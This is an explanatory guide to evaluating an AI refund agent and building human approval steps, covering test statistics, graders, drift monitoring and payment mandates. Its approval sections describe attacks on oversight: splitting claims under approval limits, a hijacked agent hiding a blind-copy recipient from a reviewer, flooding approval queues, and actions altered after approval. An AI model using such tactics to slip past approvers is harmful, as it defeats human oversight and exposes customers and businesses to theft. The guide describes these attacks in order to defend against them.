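Suppose the agent completes 300 test runs without a single false promise. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because rare failures may not have appeared. An agent that failed in 1% of runs would have a chance of just under 5% (0.99^300) of completing all 300 without a failure, and an agent with a higher failure rate would have a smaller chance. The result therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, although this doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

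The general rule is that n runs without a failure are enough to support a rate below p when:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number of runs needed without a failure. A limit of 1% takes about 300 runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. With one failure, the retailer would need about 473 runs to support the 1% limit, and with two about 628. It should fix the number of runs beforehand, because stopping when the figures look good would bias the test toward a pass.

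The standard's 3,000-run limit would still allow a failure rate just below 0.1%, or almost two forbidden actions among the retailer's 2,000 daily requests. No affordable test can show that an agent never leaks data, which is one reason to have the payment system enforce hard limits regardless of the test results.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the requests the agent will get. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 results but covers only 30 situations, and an agent that handles all of them well may still fail in a new one. Attackers violate this assumption because they look for a message that works and then send it repeatedly, so a clean record on invented attacks puts no upper limit on real losses.

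Small samples are particularly unreliable for judging an agent that makes some mistakes. If the standard is at least 98 correct decisions out of 100, an agent with a true success rate of 96% will pass 23% of the time by luck, while one with a true rate of 98% will fail 32% of the time. For a retailer with 2,000 requests a day, the difference between these two agents is 40 wrong decisions a day.

A larger sample separates the two agents much better, provided the retailer chooses both an accuracy it wants (98%) and one it won't accept (96%). With 1,000 cases and a limit of 29 errors, the better agent passes about 98% of the time and the worse one about 4%. The standard allows 29 errors rather than 20 because a limit of 20 would reject the better agent almost half the time.

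### Getting it right every time

The average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on particular requests or fails unpredictably. Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. A different metric, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises as k grows. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. But a customer asking for a refund gets only one decision, so a high pass@k doesn't show that an agent handles refunds reliably.

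If every task is equally hard and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43%. Tasks usually differ in difficulty, though, and then the same average can give a very different result:

| Mix of tasks | Average success | Success in all eight attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
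| Nine in ten always succeed and one in ten always fails | 90% | 90% |

The second figure comes from 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸. Testers therefore can't calculate pass^k from the average alone and have to repeat the individual tasks. In CoworkerBench, for instance, the best agent scored 68.2% on single runs. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have scored 32% for three successes out of three, but it scored 50%.

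To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the agent gets a case right in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them leave out the failed run. Pass^4 is therefore 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Testers then average the result over all the cases.

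Using this method, Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But the probability of answering all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in total, averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models on a single try also became large on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

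These models were still more consistent than their average scores would imply if all questions were equally hard. In that case, a model that was right 97% of the time on a single try would get all 16 answers right 61% of the time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it got wrong in only some runs.

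The retailer needs different remedies for these two kinds of failure. If the agent always misjudges opened software, one test run will expose the problem, and the retailer can send those requests to staff. If it pays 9 of 10 identical claims for leaking coffee machines and refuses the tenth, a single run will probably miss the fault, and the refused customer has good reason to feel cheated. Repeating 100 varied cases eight times each is a reasonable way to look for such inconsistency. The 1,000 separate cases still give a better estimate of how many customers get the wrong answer, since each customer asks only once.

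The benchmark's percentages don't show how well an agent will handle refunds, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had made some model fail and tested single answers without tools. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, but an agent with tools can look up an order instead of guessing.

### People and models as graders

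Software can check whether a payment exists, but most teams rely on people to judge whether the agent should have made it. Pan and colleagues, who collected their data between April and November 2025, report that 74% of deployed agents rely mainly on human evaluation. Model graders came next at 52%, followed by fixed rules at 42%. Of the 20 teams they interviewed in depth, 75% worked without a formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions.

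These percentages come from small samples. Only 31 respondents from the 86 deployed systems answered the question about evaluation, and 23 of them (74%) chose human evaluation, though they could select several methods. The 75% figure represents 15 of 20 teams. Many participants were recruited through the researchers' professional networks, and practice may have changed since 2025. Still, the reasons teams gave are likely to persist. Companies in regulated fields have little public data to build tests from, and the mistakes of an AI agent used in insurance may show up only later, as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment.

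At four minutes a case, people need 67 hours to check 1,000 refunds, at a cost of about 2,000 euros. The retailer can afford this before a release but not every week. A model can check the refunds for far less, but it makes mistakes, so the retailer has to adjust the score to account for its errors.

Suppose staff have measured the grader on runs they had already judged, and found that it passes 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. It then passes 92% of the agent's runs. If q is the agent's true success rate, the observed rate has to be:

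0.92 = 0.95 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives:

q = (0.92 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.96

The agent's true success rate is 96%, 4 points higher than the grader's figure of 92%. Out of 1,000 runs, 960 are good, and the grader passes 912 of them. It also passes 8 of the 40 bad runs, for a total of 920. Of the 80 runs it fails, 48 are good, so an engineer who treated all 80 as real failures would spend most of the time trying to fix runs that had nothing wrong with them.

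The corrected figure is very sensitive to the grader's error rates. If the grader passes 97% of good runs, the corrected figure is 93.5%, well short of the retailer's standard. If it passes 93%, the figure is 98.6%, which meets the standard. To measure the grader's 95% pass rate on good runs to within 2 points either way, staff would have to judge about 450 good runs themselves, which uses up much of the saving.

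Reviewers can save time by reading all the runs that the grader failed and a random sample of those it passed. In this example, they would read the 80 failures and find 32 real errors. A sample of 300 from the 920 passes would contain two or three more, which implies about eight among all the passes and 40 in total. They would read 380 runs instead of 1,000. Pan and colleagues report that all the interviewed teams that used model graders combined them with human review. Some sent low-confidence results to experts and spot-checked the rest.

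People who check a grader often review only the runs it failed, so they miss any bad runs it passed. Kelly and colleagues had a second model examine their grader's rejections and found that only 3% might have been acceptable. This is good evidence that the grader rarely failed a correct answer. The check didn't measure how many wrong answers the grader passed, though most questions had short, definite answers that are hard to misgrade.

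### Results for each type of request

An agent can score 98% overall and still perform badly on one type of request. Suppose one request in ten concerns a fault reported soon after the 30-day limit. The agent decides 85% of these correctly and 99.4% of all others, for an average of 98%. The late-reported faults then account for 30 of the 40 wrong decisions a day. Giving those 200 requests to staff would take about 13 hours of their time a day and remove three quarters of the agent's errors, assuming that staff decide them well.

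Real agents show much larger gaps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined the coding agents that the company's researchers use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A manager who knew only the average would trust the agents too much to write that code and too little to monitor training runs.

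A success rate can also rise for reasons other than a better agent. In the report, the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The models improved over those months, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The retailer's success rate would likewise rise if its advisers began taking difficult requests away from the agent. Rerunning a fixed set of cases would show how much of the change came from the agent.

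The score also depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI's earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), used a model to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. At the refund desk, doubtful cases are likely to include more errors than clear ones, so leaving them out would overstate the agent's performance. The retailer should count a case as a failure if staff had to step in to resolve it, and publish the number of unclear cases beside the score.

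### Shadow runs and a limited release

Testing the agent on old requests can't show how it will handle current products and frauds. In a shadow run, the agent receives copies of live requests while staff continue to decide the real ones. The agent can read orders, but software intercepts and records any payments or emails it tries to send.

If staff and the agent disagree on 70 out of 1,000 requests, a senior adviser needs to read those 70 to find out who was right, plus a sample of the rest in case both made the same mistake. In a shadow run, the customer never receives the agent's first email, so the run can't show what would happen next. For example, if that email asks for a photograph, the run ends there.

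The next step is to let the agent decide a small share of real requests, perhaps 100 a day. Software should choose them at random, because advisers may send the easy ones, and the results then won't predict how the agent does on the rest. At this volume, one employee can grade every decision in just under seven hours a day, and after ten days the retailer has 1,000 graded cases.

A limited release reduces the damage from a fault but may not reveal it. If a fault affects 1 request in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in ten days at 100 requests a day. At full volume, it would appear about twice a day. Some mistakes also take time to surface, because a customer may wait weeks to dispute a missing refund. It seems wise to hold the agent at 100 requests a day for a month, then increase the volume in two or three steps.

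### Detecting drift

An agent that passed every test in December can perform worse by March even if its operator hasn't changed it. New products arrive, customers learn which excuses the agent accepts, and the provider may update the model. Live alerts catch sudden problems, but a slow decline in decision quality usually goes unnoticed until someone grades a random sample of decisions and compares the results with those from an earlier sample.

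The sample has to be larger than most people expect. To detect a fall from 98% to 96%, the retailer needs this many graded cases in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall of this size at 80%, so the retailer would still miss one in five such falls. The middle term measures how much the two success rates vary by chance, and 0.02 is the size of the fall.

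Larger falls are much easier to detect. The next table assumes that staff grade 50 decisions a day and have already graded a baseline sample of the same size.

| Success rate falls from 98% to | Graded cases per period | Days of grading | Extra wrong decisions by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 3,820 | 76 | 1,530 |
| 96% | 1,140 | 23 | 910 |
| 94% | 370 | 7 | 600 |
| 90% | 130 | 3 | 430 |

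If the retailer only wants to know whether the agent has dropped below a fixed 98%, not whether it has improved, roughly 400 cases are enough to detect a fall to 96%. The standard is a fixed number, so there is no second sample to add uncertainty. This test is better for deciding whether the agent still meets its standard.

Model graders are more useful for detecting a change than for measuring the absolute level, because the same bias affects both periods. The grader from the earlier example would pass 93.5% of runs when the true rate is 98%, and 92% when it is 96%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 4,700 cases per period, but a model can grade all 2,000 requests a day, so it would reach that number in less than three days. By then, the agent would have made about 95 extra wrong decisions instead of 910.

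The comparison works only if the grader's accuracy stays the same. If the provider updates the grading model, or customers start sending a kind of complaint that it misjudges, the pass rate can fall even though the agent performs just as well. The retailer should keep having people grade 50 cases a day and use their grades to check the grader. It should also include every type of request in the sample, because a sharp drop in one small group's pass rate barely changes the overall rate.

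### Retesting after every change

Engineers write an agent's instructions and tests around a particular model's behavior, and Pan and colleagues found that upgrading the model can break the agent. One team had to keep an old model running alongside its replacement for this reason.

Changing an agent's settings can affect its performance as much as changing its model. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning setting from maximum to low, the share of question groups that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could be expected to answer without error fell from 67.6% to 35.3%. Gemini 4 Neon's share barely changed. If an engineer at the retailer reduces the reasoning effort to save money, the result counts as a different agent for testing purposes. The same is true when the agent gets new instructions, tools or refund policies.

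Anthropic recommends keeping regression tests for tasks the agent already handles and expecting a pass rate of nearly 100%. Every error that staff find in live work should become a new test, so that it can't return unnoticed. Anthropic also says that companies with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while others spend weeks checking it. Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in quick upgrades, but the claim is plausible.

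The retailer should run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 cases, because the cases on which they differ are more informative than the two total scores. Suppose the new version corrects 25 of the old one's errors and makes 15 new ones. The score rises by one percentage point, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time by chance. The retailer should examine the 15 new errors more closely than the improvement. If they include payments to the wrong card, it should reject the upgrade whatever the total score.

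### Giving the agent more freedom, or less

As with the passing score, the retailer should decide before release which results will change the agent's freedom. These rules use the thresholds from the standard:

| Result | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| At most 29 errors in 1,000 graded live decisions and no forbidden action | The agent moves up a step, from 100 requests a day to 500 and then to 2,000 |
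| 30 to 39 errors | The volume stays the same, and staff grade another 1,000 decisions |
| 40 errors or more | The agent goes back a step, or the engineers restore the previous version |
| One type of request falls clearly below the others | Staff take over that type |
| One confirmed forbidden action | The owner disables the tool, and the agent returns to shadow runs until it passes the 3,000-run test again |
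| A new model, or new instructions or tools | The new version repeats the release tests and starts at 100 requests a day |

The retailer should allow only one repeat after a middling result, because a mediocre agent that can keep trying will eventually pass by luck. By design, one forbidden action is enough to withdraw the agent, while even a small extension requires 1,000 good decisions. The retailer pays for some extra staff time if it stops a good agent for a week, but it can lose much more money by leaving a bad one in charge of payments.

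Raising the limit for automatic refunds from 200 to 300 euros requires evidence about refunds of that size. A good record on 30-euro kettles is weak evidence, since larger claims attract more fraud and may involve different products. If reviewers see 60 refunds between 200 and 300 euros a day, they will see 300 in five days. If the agent proposes the right decision on all 300, its error rate in that range is probably below 1%. Someone other than the usual reviewer should grade the proposals, because an approved refund shows only that a person clicked "approve". Measuring how often reviewers notice a bad refund requires a separate test.

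## Choosing which actions need approval and building the approval step

An agent that meets its performance standard will still get some decisions wrong. An approval step, which pauses the run until a person decides, can stop some of the resulting actions in time. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 live agent systems relied on some form of approval during a run. Reviewers' time is limited, so the retailer first has to decide which actions need approval.

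### Sorting the agent's actions

The retailer should sort actions rather than tools, because one tool can do both harmless and dangerous things. The refund agent can use its email tool to ask for a photograph or to promise a customer 500 euros. Five questions settle most cases:

- Does the customer's request cover the action? A customer who wants her money back for a coffee machine hasn't asked for a refund on the grinder she bought with it.
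- Can staff undo it? They can reopen a refused claim in a minute, but only if the customer complains. They can't recall an email, and they get a mistaken refund back only if the customer cooperates.
- How much harm could it do, both once and if the agent repeats the mistake until someone notices?
- Who would bear the harm? The retailer can choose to risk its own money, but a wrongly refused customer never agreed to the risk.
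- How sensitive is the data? An order for a kettle reveals little beyond an address, while an order for a blood-glucose meter suggests an illness.

The retailer should forbid any action that no customer's request could justify. It should require approval for any hard-to-undo action that also goes beyond the request, could cost someone more than a set limit, or might show personal data to the wrong person. Staff should check a sample of the other actions that have an effect outside the run. The agent can take any remaining action without review, though the trace still records it.

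| Action | Can staff undo it? | Worst likely harm | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the order the customer is writing about | Nothing to undo | None while the data stays in the run | Free |
| Send a fixed text asking for a photograph | No | One unnecessary email | Free |
| Pay up to 200 euros to the original card | Only with the customer's help | The retailer loses 200 euros | Logged and sampled |
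| Refuse a refund of up to 200 euros | Only after a complaint | The customer loses 200 euros | Logged and sampled |
| Email the outcome in its own words | No | A false promise | Logged and sampled |
| Pay or refuse a refund above 200 euros | Only with the customer's help, or after a complaint | The retailer or the customer loses the full price | Approved first |
| Refund an item the customer didn't mention | Only with the customer's help | The retailer loses the price | Approved first |
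| Answer a relative who asks about a customer's order | No | Personal data reaches the wrong person | Approved first |
| Pay to a different card, or pay more than the purchase price | Rarely | Theft | Forbidden |
| Read the orders of unrelated customers | No, once the data has left the run | A large data leak | Forbidden |

Reviewers check every request above the 200-euro limit, whether the agent decides to pay or refuse it, which comes to 100 requests a day. If they saw only payments, they could stop the agent from wrongly paying out 240 euros of the retailer's money, but not from wrongly refusing a customer the same amount.

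Software should reject forbidden actions without sending them to a reviewer. If a reviewer could approve a payment to a different card, for example, a fraudster would only have to fool one person. Customers who really have closed their old card can go to staff who check their identity.

Ordinary code should also decide which group an action belongs to. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software for building agents, includes a demonstration in which an email needs approval if its subject line contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject line, so a refund email headed "Your money is on its way" would go out unreviewed. Cheng and colleagues describe an email agent in which a language model reads the log to judge whether it is time for approval. They suggest using such judgements for ambiguous cases and fixed rules for clear ones. A refund limit is a clear case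 because the software only has to compare two numbers.

### Where to set the limit, and how people get around it

A review that takes three minutes costs 1.50 euros at 30 euros an hour. Suppose 1 large payment in 100 is wrong, the retailer loses the whole amount, and reviewers stop three quarters of the wrong ones. Reviewing a 200-euro payment then saves an average of:

0.01 × 0.75 × 200 = 1.50 euros

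The retailer breaks even at 200 euros and gains on anything larger. The three-quarters figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If reviewers stop only half of the wrong payments, the break-even point rises to 300 euros. If fraud makes 1 large payment in 50 wrong, the break-even point falls to 100 euros.

A fraudster who knows the approval limit and wants 900 euros can make five claims for 180 euros each, or persuade the agent to split one claim into five payments, and no reviewer will see any of them. Kodathala and colleagues call this threshold splitting and list it among 12 attacks on approval steps.

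The answer is a second limit on the running total. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard that Google developed for agents that shop on people's behalf, has both kinds. AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines an "amount range" for a single payment and a "budget" for all payments together. A payment fits the budget if:

amount already paid + amount requested ≤ budget

With a budget of 200 euros per customer over 30 days, the first 180-euro refund goes through. The second would bring the total to 360 euros, so it and the other three go to a reviewer. The retailer should keep similar totals for each card and delivery address, because a fraudster can open five accounts. Some honest customers will also exceed the budget, for example by returning five shirts at 50 euros each, so reviewers will get somewhat more than 100 requests a day.

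A running total can fail when several requests arrive at once. If five arrive in the same second, the system may check each one before it has recorded any payment to the customer, and all five will pass. The payment system therefore has to reserve each amount before paying it. Mismatched units can also cause errors. AP2 gives payment amounts in cents, but its example budget is 1000.00, which appears to be in dollars. If engineers compare the two without converting them, a 1,000-dollar budget will block any payment above 10 dollars.

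### Pausing the run

Most teams don't have to build the pause themselves, because agent frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for building agents) include one. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* documentation describes how its framework checks each tool call against a policy before running it. If the call needs approval, the framework halts the run and saves what it needs to continue later. OpenAI's framework works in much the same way. If the saved run is in a database, no program has to keep running while it waits for the reviewer. LangChain can also store the run in a computer's working memory, but recommends this only for testing.

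If a run pauses for days, engineers may rewrite the agent's instructions or replace a tool before it resumes. OpenAI advises storing a version number with each saved run so that the matching version of the software can resume it.

When one agent calls another, the second agent's approval requests have to reach a person. According to the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, these requests appear on the main run. If the refund agent called a separate payment agent, the reviewer would still have only one queue to watch.

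LangChain lets engineers write a condition that selects which calls need a reviewer, but it checks the condition again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer holds, LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection, and runs the tool. Suppose the retailer requires approval once a customer's refunds for the day exceed 200 euros. The agent requests a second 180-euro refund at 23:50, and a reviewer rejects it at 00:10. The daily total reset to zero at midnight, so the payment goes out. To prevent this, the condition has to use the total from the time of the request.

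### What the reviewer sees

The screen should let the reviewer decide without trusting the agent's account. For the coffee machine, it could contain the following:

| Item | Content | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact action | Pay 240.00 euros for order 58213 to the original card | The paused tool call |
| Effect | Refunds to this customer over 30 days rise from 0 to 240 euros, and recovery depends on her cooperation | The payment system |
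| Evidence | Her full message, delivery 34 days ago, the policy's text on faults, no photograph | The mail, order and policy systems |
| Alternatives | Ask for a photograph, offer a repair, refuse | A fixed list |
| Agent's reason | Faulty goods, machine leaks | The model, in a box marked as unverified |
| Deadline | 18:00 tomorrow | The approval software |

An example from Kodathala and colleagues shows why it matters where the text on an approval screen comes from. A user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. An attacker controls the agent, which adds a blind copy to the attacker's address and describes the email truthfully except for that copy. A reviewer who reads only the agent's description can't see the extra recipient, but a screen that software builds from the tool call itself shows both recipients in its title. The researchers tested 15 AI models in place of human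 reviewers, and all 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the screen built from the tool call.

Building the approval screen from the tool call helps only if it shows every part of the call. One code example in LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* reference shows the reviewer an email's recipient and subject but not its text. A reviewer at the retailer could approve an email headed "Your refund" without learning that it promises 500 euros. Another example on the same page prints all the arguments, which looks worse but is safer.

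### Approving, editing, rejecting and escalating

When a reviewer approves a call, the tool runs as proposed. Edits are more complicated. If the reviewer cuts the refund from 240 to 200 euros because the customer kept an accessory, the agent's email has to give the new amount. LangChain by default tells the model that a person replaced the call, and warns that large edits can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once. The retailer should let reviewers lower an amount but not raise it. A reviewer who changes 240 euros to 400 has made a new request, which someone else should approve.

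When reviewers reject an action, OpenAI's framework lets them send the agent a message, such as "ask for a photograph first". This is useful, but the agent may respond by proposing a refund of 199 euros, which is below the limit. The running total doesn't stop this second request because the first refund was never paid and so doesn't count towards it. After a rejection, the payment system should hold any further refund on that order until the same reviewer or a more senior one has seen it.

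LangChain also has a "respond" option for answering questions the agent asks a person. Reviewers shouldn't use it to refuse a payment, because the framework passes their message to the model as the result of a successful tool call. If a reviewer types "too late for a refund", the agent could tell the customer that her money is on its way.

Neither framework lists escalation among its decisions. The retailer can add it by leaving the request open and assigning it to a senior adviser, with the first reviewer's doubts attached.

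If nobody answers the approval request, the payment mustn't go out. In OpenAI's guides, unanswered requests stay pending, so the retailer would have to add a deadline. Cloudflare, which sells tools for running agents, gives an example in *Human-in-the-loop patterns* of an expense claim with a seven-day limit, after which the software reports an error and doesn't process the claim. In another example, the software sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. A customer would probably wait a day for a refund but not a week. When the deadline passes, the retailer should hand the case to staff, since an automatic refusal would punish the customer for the retailer's delay.

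### Tying an approval to one action

According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects against harm only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it and the approval applies only to the exact action that follows. The second condition comes from European payment rules, under which the code that confirms an online payment is valid only for the amount and payee that the payer saw.

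Their own design puts a separate program, which they call a gateway, between the agent and the systems it acts on. The gateway writes the tool call in a standard form, stores it and calculates its fingerprint, as in the retailer's log. It builds the reviewer's screen from the stored call. The reviewer's phone then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the agent can't access, and the gateway executes the stored call. If the agent tries to use an approval for 240 euros to pay 420, the fingerprints differ and the gateway blocks the payment.

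The phone doesn't display the action it signs, so the reviewer still relies on the gateway's screen. In the researchers' experiments, the phone added no measurable protection over a trustworthy confirmation screen on the agent's own machine. The retailer could reasonably start without phones, using an approval page on a server the agent can't access.

OpenAI's framework ties each approval to the ID of one tool call, except for "always approve", which lets the tool run again without asking. This permission remains in force after the software saves and reloads the run, so the retailer should switch the option off for payments. Even an ID for a single call only identifies the request and doesn't prevent its contents from changing. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks, and in half of those where they could test it, the action could still change after approval. The payment system should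 therefore compare the fingerprints itself.

An approval also needs an expiry time, separate from the reviewer's deadline. In the coffee-machine trace, the payment comes 12 seconds after the click, so the payment system could refuse any approval older than two minutes. Facts can also change while a request is waiting. For example, an adviser might refund the coffee machine by hand an hour before the reviewer opens the agent's request. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a token that contains fingerprints of the action and the data behind it. If the data have changed, the token no longer works, and the software has to ask for a new decision, choose a safer action or escalate.

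A single approval can lead to two payments. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person confirms a 500-dollar transfer and the agent receives a token that works once. The transfer succeeds, but the message confirming it gets lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new token for the same approval, and another 500 dollars leaves the account. In 10,152 test runs with three families of models, agents frequently repeated a call when it was unclear whether the first one had worked.

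Xu and colleagues solve this by counting uses of the approval instead of uses of the token. A database holds one record for each approval. The software marks the record "prepared" just before it pays and "committed" when the confirmation arrives. Because the record already exists, a repeated request can't start a second payment. Every attempt also carries the same reference, called an idempotency key. A payment provider that has already paid under that key returns the earlier result instead of paying again, but the database can't guarantee a single payment if the provider ignores the key. An ordinary server database protected against repeats as well as the researchers' more elaborate tokens did, so the retailer doesn't need the tokens.

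### Signed payment mandates

AP2 combines most of these ideas in mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2 and the transfer of the standard to an industry association. The shop receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the basket that the shop has signed, so neither works for a different basket.

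If the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket, the shop signs it, and the agent prepares the two mandates. A trusted screen displays them, and the buyer confirms, for instance with a fingerprint. Software behind the screen signs the mandates, and the shop and the payment companies check them before any money moves. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from operating that screen but allows them to operate the agent or even the shop.

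AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a buyer who won't be present for a purchase can sign an open mandate, which sets limits in advance. In its example, the agent may spend up to 200 dollars at one named shop within one hour. The agent uses its own key to sign a 199-dollar payment for a pair of trainers, and the payment companies check that the payment fits the limits. The documentation recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. A shop that is unsure about an order can also bring the buyer back to approve the final basket.

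AP2 tells agents not to present another open mandate until they receive a rejection for the previous one, which should prevent double purchases. A manipulated agent could disobey, so the companies that check the mandates should also keep count.

The protocol covers purchases, so the retailer can't use it for refunds as it stands. But its two kinds of mandate resemble what the retailer already has. The delegation token from the head of customer service sets limits in advance for refunds of up to 200 euros, like an open mandate. A reviewer's approval of a 240-euro refund for one order is like the mandate a buyer signs for a finished basket.

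### Actions, plans, results and interruptions

Approving actions individually suits the refund desk because each run contains only one payment. Agents with longer tasks may take hundreds of actions, and organisations have alternatives to approving each one.

| What the person does | Suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves each sensitive action | Few actions, each with a clear effect | The work grows with the number of actions |
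| Approves a plan before the agent starts | Many similar actions | One mistake in the plan affects every action |
| Approves the finished result | Drafts, reports and computer code | Comes too late if actions have already taken effect |
| Watches and interrupts at will | One person working alongside one agent | Depends on constant attention |

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a batch of coffee machines, and the retailer has to refund 300 customers 240 euros each. Approving each payment separately would take 15 hours, but a reviewer could check the list of orders in an hour and approve one plan for all of them. The approval should name the 300 orders and allow one refund for each, up to 240 euros per order and 72,000 in total, within two days. An instruction such as "Refund everyone affected" is too vague. With these specific limits, the payment system can enforce the plan without relying on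 the agent's judgement.

A wrong list would be expensive, so the retailer should have a second person check it and let the agent pay ten customers before the rest. If the payment system holds everything above 8,000 euros an hour and ordinary refunds use 4,000 of that, the recall payments will take about 18 hours. Staff who spot an error in the first hour can still stop most of them.

A person can approve the agent's finished emails before they are sent if the mail system holds them in an outbox. Approving finished payments works only if the retailer delays them, for example by the hour suggested earlier for cancelling bad refunds. Being able to interrupt the agent at any time suits a programmer who is watching its work and knows what it should be doing. At 83 requests an hour, nobody at the refund desk could follow the agent's work, so interrupting is useful there only after a monitor raises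 an alarm.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also pause because it lacks information. LangChain supports this with tools that send a question to a person and return the answer. The refund agent should send factual questions to the customer ("Where does the water come out?") and policy questions to staff ("Does a leak on day 34 count as a fault?").

Such questions can prevent mistakes that a fixed limit would miss, such as paying a doubtful claim for 150 euros. But the agent asks only if the model detects its own uncertainty, and a model that has misread an order may show none. The retailer should therefore encourage questions without relaxing any approval rule. It also must not treat answers as approvals. An adviser's reply that day 34 counts as a fault explains the policy but doesn't authorise a payment of 240 euros.

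It matters who answers a request for approval. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers spent two weeks attacking agents. Someone who didn't own an agent told it to carry out a destructive reset. The agent asked for confirmation twice, and the same person confirmed both times.

### Separate and second approvers

The person who wants an action shouldn't also approve it. At the refund desk, this rules out the customer, the agent, and any employee who forwarded the claim or stands to gain from it. The approval software should check this against login records, because an agent can't reliably tell from a conversation who is writing. The email agent from Cheng and colleagues is set up so that the person who starts a task is also its approver. This is sensible for a letter sent in that person's name, but not for paying out a company's money.

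For the largest refunds, the retailer can require two approvers. If each misses one bad refund in four, and they decide independently, both will miss only one in 16. But a second approver who sees that a colleague has agreed may barely look, so the software should hide the first decision until the second person has decided. It should also reject two approvals from the same login, as Cloudflare's example code does. If ten requests a day exceed 500 euros, second reviews add half an hour of work a day.

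### Urgent cases

A few refunds are urgent. For example, the retailer may have charged a customer's card ten times by mistake, leaving her unable to pay her rent. The system should move such a request to the top of the queue and alert the duty manager, with a target response time of 15 minutes. Fraudsters often invent emergencies, so the duty manager should get the same screen and apply the same rules as any other reviewer.

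Staff can approve some urgent actions in advance. If a customer writes that her coffee machine is giving off sparks, the agent should immediately send a standard, pre-approved message telling her to switch off the power at the fuse box and keep away from the machine. Actions that only stop or delay something, such as blocking a payment, shouldn't need approval.

The approval software may be down when an urgent case arrives. The duty manager could then pay up to 500 euros by hand, using her own login and recording the reason. The head of customer service could review each of these payments the next day. Giving the agent a way around the approval step would be a mistake, because an attacker would look for that bypass first.

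### How many reviewers it takes

At three minutes each, 100 approvals a day take 5 hours. Reviewing all 2,000 requests would take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 13 people on eight-hour days. The next table adds a limit of 300 euros, assuming that 60 of the 100 larger requests are for between 200 and 300 euros.

| Requests that need approval | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Cost a day | Cost spread over all 2,000 requests |
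| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 300 euros | 40 | 2 | 60 euros | 3 cents each |
| Above 200 euros | 100 | 5 | 150 euros | 7.5 cents each |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 3,000 euros | 1.50 euros each |

Reviewing everything would cost 1.50 euros a request, three times the 50 cents that the retailer's standard allows. An employee can decide a request from scratch for about 2 euros, so the agent would save at most 50 cents a request, before the cost of the model. The retailer would also need 18 full-time employees for the 700 hours of reviews a week, including weekends, plus others to cover holidays and illness.

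The requests take only five hours of work a day, but many arrive outside a single reviewer's shift. If they come in steadily and the reviewer works from 9:00 to 17:00, about 67 will be waiting each morning. The reviewer can handle 20 an hour while four new ones arrive, so the backlog is cleared shortly after 13:00. A customer who writes at 17:05 may wait until the next morning or longer. The retailer can accept that delay or pay for an evening shift.

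Attackers can flood the queue, hoping that a hurried reviewer will approve a harmful request. Kodathala and colleagues recommend limiting how fast requests can arrive and how many can be pending, merging duplicates, and locking out a requester after repeated refusals. At the refund desk, the retailer should apply the lockout to the customer's account, because locking out the agent would stop refunds for everyone.

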